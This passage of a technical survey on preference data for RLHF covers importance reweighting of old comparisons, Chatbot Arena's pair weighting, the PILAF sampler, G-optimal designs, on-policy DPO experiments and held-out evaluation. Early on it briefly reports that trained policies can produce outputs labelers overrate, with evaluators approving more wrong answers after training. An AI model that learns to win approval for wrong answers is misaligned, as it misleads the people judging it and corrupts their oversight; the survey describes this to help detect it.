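A simulated labeler makes an experiment easy to repeat, but it removes several difficulties discussed in earlier sections. Its preferences come from a single score for each output, so they cannot form a cycle or reflect disagreement between people. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a reward model could be misspecified only because it was much smaller than the labeler, and the labeler's standards could not shift between rounds.

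Experiments usually also use the simulated labeler to measure whether training succeeded. If a policy learns to produce outputs that the labeler overrates, the experiment records an improvement. In the study by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, and an experiment that treated their approval as proof of correctness would have counted this as an improvement.

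Experiments with people are fewer and smaller. The best direct comparison is still the early one by Ziegler and colleagues, in which fresh labels worked better for summarizing. More recently, *OPRIDE* (2026) used human labels to test a method for choosing informative pairs. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, or 750 per game. The method achieved the best results on all five. This shows that selecting pairs can work with noisy human answers, but the pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the test doesn't show what happens when the policy creates the outputs.

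### Reweighting old comparisons towards the current policy

If fresh labels are too expensive, engineers can make old comparisons count as though the current policy had generated them. Ackermann and colleagues do this with *importance weighting*. Each old pair gets the weight

$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and the reference policy generated the data. If the current policy is three times as likely to produce each output, the pair counts nine times. With unlimited data, the weighted fit equals the fit to fresh pairs from the current policy. This requires that people would still give the same answers, because the formula leaves out the label law on the assumption that it has not changed.

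With limited data, the weights make the fit less precise. Suppose the current policy draws 90% of its outputs from a group that made up 10% of the old policy's outputs. Only 1% of the old pairs contain two outputs from that group, but each of these pairs gets a weight of 81, so they carry 81% of the total weight. In this example, 10,000 old comparisons estimate an average about as precisely as 150 fresh ones. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be very large when the KL weight $\beta$ is small.

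The full weights were used only in a small test problem, where each output was a point in a plane. Standard training stalled there after the reward model became inaccurate, while three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the best one. For language models, the weights were raised to the power 0.001, which made them nearly equal. A pair that had become a trillion times less likely still had a weight of about 0.97, so the reward model learned from almost the same data as before.

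The method still improved results when summarizing Reddit posts. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three stages of the method, averaged over three seeds. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the winners. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

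Reweighting may explain only a small part of this gain. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the reference policy. They tested that change separately, with one seed per version.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with a reset of the optimizer and value network | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
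| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone produced about two thirds of the improvement. As Kim and colleagues point out, repeatedly moving the reference point weakens the penalty over time. Lowering $\beta$ in standard training also helped, but less than the full method did. The remaining four points are hard to interpret because single runs varied a lot. Standard training scored 64.4% in another of the paper's experiments, and changing the flattening power moved the new method's win rate between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear pattern.

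Reweighting needs no new labels and adds fairly little training time. The three-stage version took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training. It requires knowing how likely the old policy was to produce each output, which rules out comparisons from unknown sources. The policy's answers also became slightly less varied, with the number of distinct meanings in 20 samples falling from 11.9 to 11.3. The experiments did not include fresh comparisons from the current policy, so they do not show how close reweighting comes to matching the benefit of new labels.

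### Reweighting by the chance that a pair was shown

The ranking site Chatbot Arena has used weights for a different purpose, to estimate what users would have said if every pair of models had come up equally often. It weights each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would show that pair. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the frequent pair counts a tenth as much.

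These weights depend on the pair and on earlier votes, but not on the vote itself, so the fitting equation stays unbiased, as explained earlier. The weights only add noise if a Bradley-Terry model matches people's choices exactly, but when the model is misspecified, they keep the site's choice of pairs from changing the ranking that the fit converges to as votes accumulate.

In the earlier 60/40 example, importance weights that match the first trained policy put A first, as fresh pairs from that policy would, while weights that restore equal pairs put B first. Both fits use honest labels from the same people, so engineers have to decide which mixture of pairs the reward model should fit best, and collecting more data can't settle that choice.

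Reweighting is easier for Chatbot Arena because it compares a limited number of models and sets the probability of each pair. A language model has far more possible outputs, and many pairs of them are very unlikely to appear. In the same example at $\beta=0.1$, the first policy would pair B with C about once in three million comparisons, so a single such label would need a weight of about three million.

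### Choosing pairs that point towards higher true reward

Engineers can also change how the policy generates its next pairs. Training usually moves the policy in the direction that best fits the labels, which may not be the direction that raises true reward fastest. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) designed a sampling method that aligns the two directions.

They begin with DPO's implied reward, $r_\pi(y)=\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Take one pair, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in implied reward and $\Delta^*$ the difference in true reward. Improving the fit to the labels moves the policy on this pair by an amount proportional to

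$$\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta) \;\approx\; \sigma'(\Delta)\,(\Delta^*-\Delta),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. For pairs from the current policy, the direction that increases the true KL-penalized objective has the same form but without the slope. The slope is 0.25 when $\Delta=0$ and 0.045 when $\Delta=3$. Ordinary sampling therefore gives too little influence to pairs with a large predicted difference, by a factor of about 5.5 in this case.

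The sampler compensates by showing such pairs more often. Some of the time it draws both outputs from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one output from an optimistic policy proportional to $\pi(y)e^{r_\pi(y)}$ and the other from a cautious policy proportional to $\pi(y)e^{-r_\pi(y)}$. With the right balance between these options, the chance of showing a pair, in either order, is proportional to

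$$\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\,\big(2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}\big) \;=\; \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\sigma'(\Delta)}.$$

The slope cancels, so fitting the labels also moves the policy towards higher true value. The theorem includes an error term that is small when the implied rewards are close to the true ones. It also requires a separate weight for each prompt, because the balance between the two options varies by prompt.

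If the policy class can represent the best policy and labels are unlimited, the sampler affects only how quickly training finds that policy. When the class is misspecified, different samplers can lead to different policies, and this one is appealing because it follows the true objective. But the approximation is then less accurate, because some implied rewards must stay wrong.

SE-POPO, described earlier, does roughly the opposite by keeping the two outputs close in reward. It aims to limit how many labels the learner needs in the worst case when rewards vary widely, whereas Feng and colleagues aim to correct the direction of each training step. Neither theory shows which aim matters more in a real project.

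Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with another reward model of that size acting as the labeler. They collected new pairs either after each pass through the data or after every training step. In both settings, the policy reached a higher reward than with other samplers while staying closer to the reference policy. With new pairs after each pass, the method cut labeling and computing costs by more than 40%. Generating the pairs requires running both the current policy and the reference policy. The same reward model labeled the pairs and evaluated the trained policy, and it followed a single score, so the saving may not carry over to human labelers who disagree.

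Feng and colleagues credit Shi and others with an earlier, similar sampling formula, published in 2024. Shi and others arrived at it by intuition and analysed it for the simple case where every output has its own parameter.

### Mixing in pairs from a fixed design

A policy that starts with poor coverage may need very large batches before its own comparisons become useful. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose taking half the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution computed before training.

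That distribution is a *G-optimal design*, a concept from the statistics of planning experiments. It spreads samples across the features to make the largest uncertainty about any single output as small as possible. With $d$ features, a suitable design limits this uncertainty to a value that depends only on $d$, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces the output.

The procedure takes two rounds. In the first, the designed half prevents a large error on any output, so the resulting policy has good coverage of the target. In the second, that policy's own samples reduce the errors that matter most for the target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each round needs about

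$$\frac{dR^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $R$ limits the distance from the reference policy to the target and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coverage factor no longer appears. With $d=100$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula still gives 100 million comparisons per round.

The design is also hard to compute for a language model, because each prompt requires a separate calculation over every possible output. The designed outputs may be poor or strange, because they are chosen to reveal the reward rather than to please people. The theorem assumes that people judge these outputs by the same reward as ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues do not test the mixture in their main experiments.

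One experiment compared on-policy DPO with training on a fixed set of comparisons. The task was summarizing Reddit posts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two summaries of each post, and a larger reward model labelled which was better. The on-policy version repeated this for five rounds, while the off-policy version made five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version had far better win rates and rewards. The off-policy version stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. GPT-5 mini judged the win rates, so the on-policy version's advantage was not measured only by the reward model that labelled its training data.

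The on-policy version also received five times as many labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fresh outputs from that of more data. The 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues kept the number of labels equal. Separating the two benefits matters little when a reward model supplies labels at almost no expense, but is very important when people do the labeling.

In a second test, on general chat, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Off-policy training, with three passes over fixed data, raised this to 41.3%. On-policy training reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The on-policy model did not do better on every benchmark; on TruthfulQA, for example, it scored 55.5 and the off-policy model scored 57.2.

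The same experiments give some evidence that moving the reference point of the KL penalty may help for a few rounds but do harm if it continues. The REBEL algorithm (unrelated to the paper of that name discussed earlier) penalizes distance from the previous round's policy. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. When Kim and colleagues subtracted part of the reward that the policy had already absorbed, the win rate kept rising and reached 44.1%. This fits their prediction that the original version eventually pushes the policy too far, though the differences are small. In the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, a similar change to the penalty helped, and the full method was still improving slightly in its fifth stage.

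### Testing on comparisons that the policy did not generate

All of these methods change the data that the reward model learns from, so its accuracy on that data is a poor guide to whether they worked. A held-out set of comparisons from a source that the policy does not influence is a more independent check. Engineers could build this set from the outputs of other models, human writers and the reference policy, label it once, and never train on it.

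Common validation sets can reveal overfitting, but they do not cover good outputs that the policy has stopped producing. Christiano and colleagues held out part of their data for each reward model, but those clips came from the same agent as the training clips. Wolf and colleagues evaluated on 2,000 new instructions, but the policy still wrote the answers.

In the earlier example with a sampling cut-off, the faulty reward model gives C, the best output, a score of −2 instead of 2, so the policy never shows C to labelers. The faulty model and the true reward have the same loss, 0.650, when each is tested on pairs from its own policy. On a held-out set with equal numbers of all three pairs, the true reward's loss is 0.51 and the faulty model's is 1.57. The faulty model would agree with labelers on 37% of these comparisons, compared with 78% for the true reward, so even a hundred labels would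 probably expose the problem. This check works only if a source other than the policy produces C.

Engineers could also use a held-out set to detect when a reward model has forgotten what it learned in earlier rounds, which is a risk if they fit it only to the latest round. Testing every reward model on the same pairs would also let them compare rounds.

With some additional labeling, engineers can use the same held-out pairs to test whether the policy has changed how people judge. They could randomly assign labelers to spend a week with either the policy's outputs or other material, then have both groups judge the pairs. They would need about 1,150 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 73% to 78%. Asking the same labelers again after a few months would give weaker evidence, since their answers might have changed for other reasons.

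Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons from the starting policy misses new mistakes on outputs that only the current policy produces. In a small test problem studied by Ackermann and colleagues, the first reward model was accurate on the starting policy's outputs but became unreliable as the policy moved away from them, which such a test would not have detected. Engineers therefore also need fresh labels on the current policy's outputs, including a random sample kept out of training.

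A poor result on held-out pairs can also be ambiguous. If the reward model is misspecified, fitting the current policy's pairs better may require fitting the held-out pairs worse, which does not necessarily make the policy worse. Held-out labels also cannot reveal an error that every labeler shares, such as approving a convincing false proof.
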